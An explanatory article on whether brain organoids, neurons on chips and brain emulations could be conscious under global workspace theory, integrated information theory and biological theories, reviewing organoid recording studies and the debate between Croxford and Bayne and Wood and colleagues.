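# Brain organoids, neurons on chips and brain emulations: which of them rival theories of consciousness would flag

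## The three kinds of system and the three families of theory

Neural organoids, neurons on a chip and brain emulations are artificial systems that copy either a brain's material or its activity. Organoids and chip cultures consist of living neurons, while emulations reproduce a brain's activity in a computer. Scientists build these systems for purposes such as studying disease or working out how nervous systems function, but all of them raise the question of whether a laboratory could make something that has experiences. The answer depends on what consciousness requires, and theories of consciousness differ about that.

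A neural organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue, grown from stem cells, that organises itself to resemble part of a developing brain. A cortical organoid resembles the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that most neuroscientists associate with perception and thought. Researchers use organoids to watch human neurons develop, which they can hardly do inside a living person. They can also join two or more organoids into an assembloid by letting them grow together until their cells connect, or transplant an organoid into an animal's brain. An organoid left in its dish has neurons that fire and form connections, but it has no sense organs, no muscles and no body to regulate.

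Neurons on a chip are living neurons grown on an electrode array, a grid of contacts that can both stimulate the cells and record from them. The culture doesn't have to resemble any brain region. Unlike a plain organoid, it can exchange signals with something outside itself. In a closed loop, software uses the culture's firing to change a real or simulated environment, for example by moving a paddle in a video game, and feeds the result back as stimulation. Researchers call the work biocomputing when its purpose is to process information for a user.

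A brain emulation is a computer model, with no living cells, whose builders try to capture a particular brain's activity in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. They typically start from a map of the neurons and their connections and add equations for how each neuron behaves. A conventional computer then calculates what the network would do. In neuromorphic hardware, by contrast, the physical circuits on the chip follow the layout of a network of neurons. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether this difference determines if a system could be conscious or is irrelevant.

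### Why a moratorium's supporters would look for shared cases

Some philosophers and scientists, including Thomas Metzinger, want a moratorium, or temporary ban, on research that might create conscious artificial systems, because they worry that such systems could suffer. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth warns that artificial consciousness could create new forms of suffering in large numbers, and that people might not recognise this suffering if it looked nothing like their own.

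A ban has to specify what it forbids, which is difficult because scientists disagree about how to explain consciousness. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that counted more than 200 approaches. A rule based on any one of them would look arbitrary to everyone who held another. It might also restrict the wrong laboratories, because a program that is no more conscious than a calculator on one theory can be a serious risk on another.

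Supporters of a moratorium therefore have a reason to look for an agreed core, a set of systems that all the theories under consideration flag. If such a set exists, regulators could act on it without first deciding which theory is true. Living neural tissue is an obvious place to look, since the objection that a system is only software doesn't apply to it.

The strategy relies on three families of theory, a small sample of the 200 theories. These families also draw mostly on the same evidence, from humans and other animals with whole brains, so they could all be wrong about a piece of tissue in the same way. Agreement among them would make a precaution easier to defend, but it would not show that the tissue is conscious.

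### Consciousness and sentience

Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences at all. Seth quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's usual formula, that for a conscious organism "there is something it is like to be that organism". The experience need not be emotional, clever or about oneself, so a bare sensation of grey would count.

Sentience, in the sense that matters for suffering, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, because a system could in principle have experiences without any of them feeling good or bad. Seth points out that some researchers who work with cultured neurons use the word to mean only responsiveness to stimulation, which a thermostat also has, without implying any experience.

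The argument for a moratorium rests mainly on suffering, so even if a theory counts a system as conscious, that alone does not make the full case for protecting it. Some philosophers hold that any experience, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, gives a system moral status. Others first require evidence that the system has good or bad feelings.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed it into a claim about brains, called the global neuronal workspace. Brains do a great deal without awareness. One process analyses colour, another picks out faces and another prepares a movement, all at the same time. According to the theory, a content becomes conscious when it is available to the other processes as well as the one that produced it. This implies four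 conditions that an investigator could look for in a system.

- There must be specialised processes: several parts that do different jobs and can run in parallel. In tissue, that would mean regions or groups of cells that respond to different things.
- There must be a workspace of limited capacity, so that contents compete for entry and most of them lose.
- There must be ignition. When a content wins, activity does not rise gradually with the strength of the stimulus but jumps and sustains itself across distant areas.
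- There must be broadcast, which makes the winning content available to the specialised processes at large, so that the system can remember it, act on it or report it.

Proponents of global neuronal workspace theory think that, in the human brain, the prefrontal cortex plays a leading part in the last two. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) records their testable prediction that the prefrontal cortex will ignite briefly between about 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after a picture appears, and again when it disappears.

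Synchronised bursts of firing across a culture do not meet these conditions. All the neurons in a dish can fire at once even if no content has won a competition and there are no separate processes to receive it. An investigator would have to show what the activity represents and which parts of the culture use it.

The theory sets no minimum size, so a toy network with a handful of modules and one shared buffer might meet most of its conditions, though few people would call it conscious. It is also unclear whether the conditions are sufficient in every system. Seth observes that many theories describe mechanisms in creatures already believed to be conscious and do not offer conditions that would be sufficient in any system. If the conditions are sufficient and consciousness is a matter of computation, the material makes no difference. A good enough emulation could then qualify, and being alive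 would not help a culture qualify.

### Integrated information theory

Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began to develop in 2004, work in the opposite direction. They start from features that they take every experience to have and infer what a physical system must be like to account for them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) lists five such features, besides the fact that experience exists: an experience exists for its subject, is specific, is unified, has definite borders and has internal structure. Each has a matching physical condition about causes and effects. The system's parts must affect one another in a specific way, and they must do so as a whole that any division would disrupt. The system must also have a definite boundary, and subsets of its parts must have overlapping causes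 and effects of their own. The paper presents these conditions as both necessary and sufficient. This is unusually bold, because it means a system could be conscious without being alive, having a body or performing a task.

Two units are enough to show how the measurement works. Let A and B each be on or off, and let each copy the other's previous state. The present state of the pair then fixes the next state with probability 1. Cut the connection from B to A and put random noise in its place. A now lands in the right state only half the time, so the probability of the pair's next state drops to ½. IIT expresses the loss as

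φ = p × log₂(p ÷ p′)

where p is the probability with the system intact and p′ the probability after the cut. For this cut the result is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½), which is 1 bit.

If A takes its signal from outside and passes it to B, but B sends nothing back, cutting the route from B to A changes nothing. The two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and φ is 0. The full procedure makes the same calculation for causes as well as effects, keeps the smaller figure, and uses the cut that does the least damage relative to the connections it could affect. A single cut that changes nothing therefore brings φ for the whole system to zero. For φ to be above zero, a system must have recurrence, meaning loops through which its parts affect each other in both directions.

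The 2014 statement of the theory, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, illustrates the contrast with two light detectors. The first consists of a sensor and a second element that stores whether the sensor was on and makes the sensor more sensitive to the next flash. The theory counts this device as minimally conscious. Its experience would be something like "it is like this rather than not like this", without any sense of light, and a temperature detector with the same wiring would have the same experience. The second detector passes its signal forward to an output and receives no feedback. The theory counts it as unconscious, along with any other purely feedforward system, however large and capable.

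Small φ also determines the boundaries of a conscious system, because among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φ counts. In an example by Albantakis and colleagues, a pair of units scores 0.17, one of its members scores 0.06, and the pair plus a third unit scores 0.13, so the pair is the candidate. A separate quantity, capital phi (Φ), measures the amount of consciousness by adding up the values of all the causal distinctions within the set with the highest φ and the relations among them. Φ depends heavily on wiring. Six units in a one-way ring reach 7.65, while six units in a lattice of specialised, cross-connected elements reach 6,747. IIT's proponents use the same contrast to explain why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but a modular layout, seems to contribute nothing to experience.

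Under IIT, a system's behaviour is a poor guide to whether it is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues describe three tiny circuits that each count eight coins before opening a tollgate. The circuits behave identically and pass through the same sequence of overall states, but one has a Φ of 21.01, another has a Φ of 3.64, and the third splits into fragments. The same reasoning leads IIT's proponents to deny that a conventional computer would have anything like human experience, whatever program it ran. A lack of activity is also a poor guide, because neurons that could fire contribute even when they are not firing. Only neurons that have lost the ability to respond stop contributing. A quiet culture may therefore still pass IIT's test, although it fails the workspace theory's test for ignition.

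Nobody can carry out the calculation on tissue. In a system of *n* units, the relations alone can number up to 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1, and Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, identify a more basic problem. The formulas require the probabilities of the next state given only the present one, but in brains, as scientists usually model them, the past matters as well, so Φ is undefined. Laboratories measure proxies instead. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. It falls in deep sleep and anaesthesia, but it has no mathematical link to Φ in a realistic brain.

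Barrett and colleagues also point out that, on IIT as it stands, all matter belongs to some conscious patch, though most patches have next to no content. Finding more than zero integrated information in a dish of neurons would therefore not distinguish it from nearly everything else. This makes IIT awkward for regulators, because a meaningful ban would require someone to choose a threshold for a quantity that cannot yet be measured.

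### Three biological claims

People who say consciousness is biological may mean any of three things, and the same tissue can meet the criteria for one but not another.

The broadest claim is that a conscious system must consist of living cells, or at least be alive. Seth defends a version of this view, called biological naturalism, which holds that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He argues that brains, unlike computers, have no clear separation between what they do and what they are made of. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to prevent harmful by-products of their own metabolism from building up. A model that copies the pattern of firing but omits the chemistry may therefore leave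 out something that matters for consciousness. Just as a computer simulation of rain doesn't make anything wet, a simulation of a process need not be an instance of that process.

Defenders of silicon minds answer with a thought experiment. If a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that had exactly the same inputs and outputs, the person would go on behaving as before, and it seems odd that their consciousness would fade with no outward sign. Seth, following other critics, replies that such perfect substitutes are probably impossible and that the thought experiment assumes what it has to prove. He does not claim to have refuted the other side, and he allows that life might not have to be carbon-based.

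This condition is easy to check. Organoids and cultured neurons meet it, but an emulation on a computer does not. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and yeast also meets it.

A more demanding claim is that a system must regulate a body, or at least its own survival, to be conscious. Seth bases this claim on predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts its incoming signals and corrects the predictions when they fail. Many of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them in order to keep blood pressure, temperature and energy within the range the animal needs to survive. On this account, emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation. An organoid in a dish has no heart or gut to regulate, and technicians control its temperature and supply its nutrients.

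It is unclear, though, at what level the condition must be met. Every living cell maintains itself, and Seth thinks this matters because he traces the drive to stay alive down to single neurons. A dish of neurons trivially meets the condition if self-maintenance by individual cells is enough, but not if the system must combine many bodily signals and act on them to survive. Seth considers a body and an environment very important and perhaps necessary, but he also finds it conceivable that living tissue could be conscious without either, which is why he calls cerebral organoids an interesting test case.

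The remaining claim, made by the neuroscientists Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, is that consciousness originates below the cortex, in the upper brainstem and nearby structures that wake the brain and generate basic feelings. Merker drew on children born without most of their cerebral cortex, who nevertheless wake and sleep, smile, cry and respond to people they know. Panksepp showed that electrical stimulation deep in an animal's brain produces rage, fear or eager searching, and that the animal will work to switch some of these states on and others off. Solms adds that slight damage to the core of the brainstem can cause coma, whereas people can lose large amounts of cortex and remain awake. Critics answer that the brainstem may be necessary for consciousness without generating it, as a power supply is for a lamp's light. The children's behaviour also cannot by itself prove that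 they have experiences.

These neuroscientists consider a cortical organoid close to the least likely candidate for consciousness one could grow, however large it gets, because they think the cortex is secondary. Tissue that resembled the brainstem would worry them more. Solms does not require the cells to be alive, and has argued that engineers could in principle build the mechanism of feeling into a machine. Biological theories can therefore disagree about both emulations and organoids. An emulation that included a working brainstem and bodily needs might satisfy Solms but fail Seth's requirement of life, while a cortical organoid would meet Seth's requirement but not satisfy Solms.

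The theories also differ in what consciousness would imply about suffering. Solms and Panksepp hold that consciousness begins in feeling, so on their view any conscious system is sentient. Workspace theory does not imply this, because broadcast content can be entirely neutral. IIT's proponents leave mood and emotion off their list of features essential to experience, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that the theory could capture a capacity for suffering.

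### How the theories stand

None of these theories has enough support to settle a hard case alone. Research on them has long tended to confirm them. In a survey that Cleeremans and colleagues cite, only 15% of experiments ended up challenging a theory, and 7% were designed in advance to test more than one.

In the Cogitate Consortium's study, reported by Ferrante and colleagues, proponents of workspace theory and of IIT agreed with neutral researchers, before anyone collected data, on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. The neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams used brain scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. The predictions concerned where in the cortex the content of an experience shows up, how the brain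 maintains it while the picture stays in view, and which areas synchronise.

The results supported some predictions of both theories and contradicted others. As workspace theory predicted, the prefrontal cortex carried information about whether a person was seeing a face or an object. But it showed no sign of which face or object it was, and little sign of which way it was turned, although people plainly saw both. The second ignition expected when the picture vanished did not appear in the predicted form at any of 655 prefrontal electrodes. As IIT predicted, activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture in some places. The sustained synchronisation that should have held the network together was missing, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the researchers needed to look.

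The consortium declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace proponents have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out another test of the two theories against each other, in monkeys and mice.

The results matter less for organoids and emulations than the headlines suggested. The experiment tested where in an adult human brain each theory locates consciousness, but assessing a dish or a computer means applying the theory's core idea, which is broadcast for one theory and integrated information for the other. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that these core ideas are hard to test directly, and that a proponent could change the location and keep the core. The experiment did not test the biological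 claims at all. The study is therefore a good reason to hold both theories tentatively, but it gives a cautious regulator little reason to stop consulting either.

### Three ways to flag a system

When somebody reports that a theory flags an organoid, the report can mean three quite different things.

Saying that a theory flags a system can mean that the system meets the theory's conditions. This positive finding requires evidence about the system and a theory whose conditions are sufficient for consciousness. IIT offers such conditions. The claim that consciousness needs living cells states only a necessary condition, so a culture that satisfies it has met one requirement out of an unknown number.

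A flag can mean that nobody can rule out that the system meets a theory's conditions, either because evidence is missing or because the theory is too vague or too hard to compute to give an answer. Such flags are easy to raise, and perversely, the less measurable a theory is, the more systems it flags. For almost any densely looped network, nobody can use IIT to rule out a rich experience, because nobody can calculate the network's Φ. The philosopher Jonathan Birch's term "sentience candidate" sets a higher standard. It applies to a system whose sentience is not established but is a realistic possibility based on evidence, rather than one we merely can't rule out through ignorance.

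A flag can also mean that the present system fails a theory's conditions but a foreseeable successor would meet them. For example, a cortical organoid has no brainstem, but laboratories can join organoids that resemble different brain regions. Such a flag applies more to a line of research than to any particular system, and it is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Anyone who raises it should be able to name the missing condition and the step that would supply it, rather than just say that organoids are getting more complex.

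The same tissue can meet some theories' conditions and fail others. A living culture with looped connections and no known division of labour among its cells meets IIT's condition in the thin sense that its integrated information is presumably above zero, and no one can rule out that the amount is substantial. As far as anyone can tell, it fails workspace theory's condition, though a later version with distinct, communicating regions might meet it. It satisfies the demand for living cells but lacks a brainstem. It would be a mistake to count these four results as votes for consciousness, or even for precaution, because they answer different questions.

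## Cortical organoids kept in a dish

A cortical organoid shows no recognisable behaviour, so any evidence about whether it is conscious has to come from its anatomy and electrical activity. Researchers now know a fair amount about both, and most of the disagreement is about how to interpret them.

### How organoids grow and what they lack

Researchers grow cortical organoids from stem cells that can still turn into any tissue, which come from embryos or from reprogrammed adult cells. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids*, put about four million stem cells in a small well and kept it rotating. Within a day the cells had clumped into floating spheres. Chemicals steered them towards becoming cortex, while growth factors first made the cells multiply and then helped them mature. After about a month, the team only had to change the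 liquid every three or four days.

The cells mostly organize themselves. Immature cells gather around a central cavity, much as they do in an embryo, and the neurons they produce form concentric layers. At one month, more than 70% of the cells in these organoids were still immature. Between three and six months, most were either excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, or glia, which support neurons. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, appeared mainly after six months and made up about 15% of the neurons by the tenth month.

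This recipe produces tissue resembling a single region. If researchers leave out the steering chemicals, they get an unguided organoid, which some call a whole-brain organoid, though that name overstates what it contains. Quadrato, Nguyen and colleagues examined gene activity in more than 80,000 cells from 31 unguided organoids (*Cell diversity and network dynamics in photosensitive human brain organoids*, 2017). At six months, only about a third of the organoids contained a recognisable group of forebrain cells. Nearly all contained retinal cells, and nearly all had some cells with active muscle genes.

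Even a well-developed cortical organoid has no hemispheres, lobes, hippocampus or cerebellum. It also has no thalamus, which relays almost all sensory signals to the cortex. Most organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from outside, which limits them to a few millimetres across. The 2026 review *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes their network activity as immature and simplified, and lists the absence of long-range connections among the reasons for caution.

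Some of these limits are weakening. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, point to organoids with vessel-like networks, others with microglia (the brain's immune cells), and scaffolds and fluid channels that keep tissue alive for longer. Lifespan is much less of an obstacle than it was. Quadrato and colleagues kept organoids for up to 13 months, and *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years* describes some that grew for more than five years, with cells that kept maturing on a human schedule. "Record" in that title means that the state of the cells reflected how long they had been growing, not that the tissue remembered anything or felt time pass. A five-year-old organoid also isn't comparable to the cortex of a five-year-old child, which has had years of input from a thalamus, a body and other people.

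### The honeybee comparison

By a common estimate, the largest cortical organoids have one to two million neurons. A honeybee has only about a million, yet it can learn colours and scents, find its way home over several kilometres, and tell other bees where food is. If a million neurons might be enough for a bee to feel something, it seems arbitrary to rule out the same for an organoid with twice as many.

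The organoid's neuron count in this comparison is uncertain. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper figure of tens of millions of neurons, which Wood and colleagues call typical. But Trujillo and colleagues describe their organoids as about a million times smaller than a human brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so at the same density such an organoid would have only about 86,000. Young tissue packs its cells more tightly, which would raise the number, but many of those cells are glia or immature cells rather than mature neurons.

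Even an exact neuron count would settle little about whether an organoid is conscious. A bee's neurons form separate centres for vision, smell, memory and steering, and they connect to eyes, antennae, legs and wings. Rewiring them at random would leave their number unchanged, but the bee would no longer function. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* (2024) argues that the arrangement of neurons affects what a network can compute, and proposes judging organoids by their architecture. The human cerebellum also shows that a large number of neurons need not contribute to experience.

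People take the possibility of bee sentience seriously mostly because of how bees behave. Nobody infers that a bee might be sentient from its neuron count alone, so comparing neuron counts can't show that an organoid might be sentient either. The comparison does weaken a common sceptical argument, since having far fewer neurons than the human brain's 86 billion is not, by itself, a good reason to dismiss an organoid.

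### What the recordings show

An experiment by Trujillo and colleagues did the most to raise concern. They placed organoids in eight wells, each with 64 electrodes, and recorded them weekly for ten months. Long silences alternated with short bursts in which neurons across the culture fired together. At two months, a burst came about every 20 seconds. From four months, a second peak of activity followed the first by 300 to 500 milliseconds, and by six months the bursts contained a rhythm of two or three cycles a second. The timing of the bursts then became steadily less regular.

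The rhythm depended on organised circuits. Loose balls of human neurons did not produce it. When the team blocked inhibitory signals in the organoids, the bursts continued but the rhythm disappeared.

Bursts separated by silence also appear in the brains of babies born early. The researchers took scalp recordings from 39 preterm infants, aged 24 to 38 weeks counted from the mother's last period, and chose 12 features that they could also measure in organoids. They trained a statistical model to estimate an infant's age from those features, then applied it unchanged to the organoids. Its estimates were poor for organoids younger than 25 weeks, but for older ones the average estimate rose roughly in step with real age. The estimates showed no such trend for mouse neurons, flat cultures of human neurons or cultured cells from human fetal brains.

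This is good evidence that some of the timetable for early brain activity is built into the tissue, but much weaker evidence that an organoid resembles an infant's brain. Most of the 12 features describe how often bursts occur and how long they last, because the skull distorts other parts of an infant's signal. Some features, such as the number of bursts per hour, changed similarly with age in both groups, but others did not. A model of this kind also returns an age for any recording, so an estimate of 30 weeks doesn't mean the organoid is in the same state as a 30-week infant's brain. Trujillo and colleagues do not claim that their organoids are functionally equivalent to a cortex of any age.

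The resemblance also doesn't establish that organoids have experiences. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) argues that nobody has shown this burst pattern to be involved in consciousness. The pattern may simply be part of how a cortex becomes ready for later use. Scientists also don't know when, or whether, a fetus becomes conscious, so the infants' recordings are not a reliable benchmark for consciousness.

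Quadrato and colleagues tested whether light could affect organoids that had grown retinal cells. They delivered 90 flashes of green light, each a fifth of a second long and five seconds apart, and compared how often neurons fired in the five minutes before and after. They recorded 25 cells in ten organoids. In four of the ten organoids, at least one cell fired less after the flashes.

A lower firing rate does not show that the organoids could see. The experiment did not test whether the tissue could tell one pattern of light from another, and the organoids had no lens to form an image. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the light had changed only the light-sensitive cells or had changed the wider network through them. Even so, the result complicates the usual description of organoids as cut off from the world. An unguided organoid can grow a crude light sensor, although it has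 no way to act on what the sensor detects.

The most recent results concern the order in which neurons fire. The neuroscientists Tal Sharf and Kenneth Kosik have led much of this work. Sharf and colleagues (2022), in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, had already found many weak connections around a much smaller skeleton of strong ones. A benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, made the firing more uniform. This shows that the tissue has working receptors for the drug, but it doesn't show that the tissue was conscious.

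The two groups then looked for repeated firing sequences, as van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues report in *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*. They laid slices of organoid on a chip that could record from 1,024 of its 26,400 sites at once. In eight organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons they detected fired at least twice in every burst. These neurons kept a consistent order from one burst to the next, and that order remained stable over several hours. When the team shuffled the data while keeping average firing rates the same, the sequences vanished. Slices of newborn mouse cortex produced similar sequences, but flat cultures of mouse neurons did not.

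Because the organoids had never received sensory input, the researchers concluded that development alone can set up these sequences. The final version of the study, by van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, extends the finding to unguided organoids as well as forebrain ones. UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025) describes the instructions as being "for understanding the world", but the experiment did not test understanding. In adult brains, similar sequences accompany memory and navigation, but an organoid has no past events to recall and no environment to navigate. The sequences may instead be a structure that a brain later uses to record information.

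Wood and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Kosik, who helped to find the sequences, argues that organoids are not yet conscious. He describes a preconfigured state that exists without any experience and is ready to encode experience when it comes. He therefore does not regard the sequences as evidence of consciousness.

### What each theory makes of an organoid

Owen and colleagues ask what an organoid would need to be conscious according to three theories: global workspace theory, IIT and the Temporal Circuit Hypothesis. According to the Temporal Circuit Hypothesis, consciousness depends on a regulated alternation between two brain networks, one that deals with the self and another that directs attention to the surroundings. A daydreaming driver who suddenly has to avoid another car switches from the first to the second. The anterior insula controls the switching. Brain scans show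 that people under anaesthesia or with certain brain injuries enter both network states less often.

An organoid would therefore need something that represents its surroundings, something that represents itself, and a regulator that switches between them. A cortical organoid has no known equivalent of any of these. Owen and colleagues think artificial sensors might one day supply the first. Representing the self is harder, because researchers who study human volunteers can assume there is a subject to ask, but it is unclear whether an organoid is a subject at all.

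The conditions of global workspace theory are also hard to apply to an organoid. The theory requires specialised systems, which investigators identify in an adult brain by what they do. Broca's area, for example, is called a language area because it is active during speech. An organoid doesn't speak, see or move, so investigators can't use this method on it. The connections that carry a broadcast across a human brain are centimetres long, whereas a whole organoid measures a few millimetres.

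Neither difficulty is decisive. The theory concerns the roles that parts play, and a small piece of tissue might fill those roles in an unfamiliar way. But it is unclear what contents would compete to enter the workspace of an organoid with no senses. Van der Molen and colleagues describe such firing sequences as building blocks of broadcasting in the brain, but their recordings did not identify any specialised systems that received and used a message. Nothing known about cortical organoids shows that they meet the theory's conditions, though nobody has proved that they don't.

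Of the three theories, IIT most readily implies that an organoid has some consciousness, because it does not require senses, a self or a division of labour. Some part of an organoid is likely to meet IIT's conditions because its connections form loops. According to Croxford and Bayne, Christof Koch, a leading advocate of IIT, has suggested that some organoids would probably have enough integrated information to indicate consciousness.

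Even if an organoid is conscious according to IIT, it might have hardly any consciousness, and the conscious part might not be the whole organoid. If it has a few strong connections among many weak ones, several small clusters might each count as conscious. Researchers have proposed adapting the perturbational complexity index as a stand-in for IIT's calculation.

Owen and colleagues also point out that IIT's conditions don't mention neurons, so if the cells of a kidney organoid formed the right kind of causal structure, that structure would also be conscious under IIT. Supporters can accept this awkward consequence or hope to show that only neurons form such structures. Most people who worry about cortical organoids do so because the tissue resembles a brain, but under IIT that resemblance carries no weight in itself.

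The biological views split, because a cortical organoid is alive but regulates itself only cell by cell and has no brainstem.

Merker holds that consciousness begins in the brainstem. Laboratories have also grown organoids that resemble the midbrain and hypothalamus, though these attract less public attention than "mini-brains" made of cortex. Jonathan Birch and the philosopher Heather Browning have argued that, if Merker is right, a working midbrain organoid would raise a reasonable suspicion of consciousness. Croxford and Bayne read Merker differently. They take him to require a midbrain that combines signals from the body with signals from outside. An isolated midbrain organoid receives neither, so on their reading no organoid alone in a dish would meet his requirement.

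### Is it premature to dismiss the possibility?

Croxford and Bayne think that isolated organoids are not plausible candidates for consciousness, though they don't claim to have proved that such organoids are unconscious. They think precaution is justified only if consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that most experts share. Newborn babies, many animals and some patients with severe brain damage pass this test. Croxford and Bayne argue that organoids fail it, based on two conditions that many otherwise different theories share.

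Wood and colleagues think researchers have been too quick to treat consciousness in organoids as impossible or decades away. They reach the opposite conclusion from Croxford and Bayne about who bears the burden of proof. They argue against other sceptics by name, including Kosik and the legal scholar Henry Greely, but several of their arguments also bear on Croxford and Bayne's.

The two papers disagree less about cortical organoids than their titles suggest. Wood and colleagues limit their case to unguided organoids and assembloids, and accept that an organoid of a single brain region may lack the integrated structure that some theories require. Croxford and Bayne's argument covers every organoid without sensory input or motor output, whichever brain regions it resembles. So neither paper argues that an ordinary cortical organoid is conscious.

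Croxford and Bayne's first condition is that a brain has a real chance of being conscious only if it has had a body and has sensed and acted through it. They point out that every system known to be conscious has such a history. A body also shapes the brain as it grows. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten never gain normal vision, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults can recover it even after decades. On this argument, dreams are not a counterexample, because the dreaming brain has already spent years connected to a body.

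The condition is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Until recently, every brain grew inside a body, so the fact that all conscious brains have had one can't show which part of that history matters. The cataract cases show that early input is necessary for sharp vision and for recognising shapes, but not that it is necessary for any experience at all, and the patients do see something after their operations. These cases are better evidence that an organoid would have experience very different from ours than that it would have none.

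Wood and colleagues answer arguments of this kind by saying that networks already develop without input. The firing sequences strengthen that reply, because they are more orderly than many people expected in isolated tissue. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, leaves open whether organoid networks need inputs to mature, and cites cortical organoids that resembled the brain of a 19-to-24-week fetus after only two and a half months. But Croxford and Bayne can accept all of this. A network may become orderly without becoming the kind that supports experience, and neither side has the evidence needed to show whether firing sequences make the difference.

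Their second condition is that a conscious system must represent things. They argue that activity in an organoid represents something only if some part of the system uses it as a representation. Similarly, if seaweed on a beach happens to form the word "dragon", it doesn't mean anything until somebody reads it. Copying the structure of a brain would therefore not be enough. A 3D-printed model of the cortex's map of the body has the right shape but doesn't represent a hand, because nothing uses it that way.

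This argument is stronger, and Wood and colleagues have no good answer to it. They suggest that synchronised activity spreading between groups of neurons is a limited kind of broadcast. But workspace theorists count spreading activity as a broadcast only if it carries content that the receiving systems can use. The light-sensitive organoids come closest to a counterexample, since their activity at least depends on something outside them. Quadrato and colleagues did not show that other neurons in the same organoid used this activity to distinguish light from dark. If a later experiment did, Croxford and Bayne's case would be harder to make for that organoid.

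Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that IIT is an exception to both conditions. It requires neither a history in a body nor representations, so their argument gives an IIT supporter no reason to change their mind. Croxford and Bayne respond that anyone who wanted precautions for organoids on the basis of IIT would have to extend them to thermostats and certain abstract grids. This is partly right, but consciousness comes in degrees under IIT, so its supporters can consistently care more about a large looped network than about a thermostat. The grids are a more serious problem for them, because some simple, regular structures would score very highly, and few people would want to protect those.

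Wood and colleagues' most ambitious argument is about development. Heart organoids begin to beat once they are mature enough, and brain organoids run the same genetic programme that leads to consciousness in a child. Wood and colleagues therefore ask sceptics to explain why consciousness should be the one brain function that fails to appear. They also see a contradiction in praising organoids as faithful models of the brain while denying that they could have its most notable feature.

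The comparison with heart tissue assumes that a clump of cortex can be conscious alone, which is what it is supposed to establish. A clump of heart cells can beat because a single heart cell can beat alone. Sceptics also aren't treating consciousness as a special case, since organoids can't recognise faces, form memories of events or control breathing either. These abilities depend on connections that the tissue doesn't have. An incomplete model can still be useful. Researchers can learn how a virus damages young neurons from tissue that reproduces that damage and little else.

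Wood and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise confident forecasts. Some sceptics have relied on limits such as the lack of blood vessels, short lifespans and missing cell types, but laboratories have made progress on all of these. Predicting that organoids will not become conscious for decades requires knowledge of both future techniques and the conditions for consciousness, and nobody knows those conditions. Wood and colleagues also cite a survey in which organoid scientists mostly set the issue aside, but this is better evidence about the scientists' priorities than about the tissue.

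They also allow that a mature network might have all the right activity and no experience. Together, the arguments support Croxford and Bayne on present cortical organoids, and Wood and colleagues on sweeping claims about later ones. An unguided organoid that could sense something and use the information would need a fresh assessment.

### Assuming consciousness and asking what kind

Since nobody can establish whether an organoid is conscious, Takuya Niikawa and colleagues, in *Human brain organoids and consciousness* (2022), propose to assume for now that it is and to ask what kinds of experience it could have. This question bears more directly on ethics than whether an organoid is conscious, because it includes how much an organoid could enjoy or suffer. Croxford and Bayne object to the assumption, arguing that failing to rule something out is not enough to justify precautions. The question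 about kinds of experience is still worth asking, even for someone who accepts the assumption only for the sake of argument.

A cortical organoid could not see a room or feel a cut, because nothing carries such information to it. It also lacks the memories, wants and emotional system behind the panic or loneliness that people often imagine a brain in a dish would feel. If it had experiences at all, they might be something like a bare, unchanging sensation that is neither good nor bad.

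The most important question is whether organoids could feel pain. Wood and colleagues point out that the gene activity of some organoids resembles that of a fetal brain at up to 24 weeks, just before connections form between the thalamus and the cortex. Some researchers think a fetus needs those connections to feel pain. But a cortical organoid has no thalamus, so it can't form them however long it lives.

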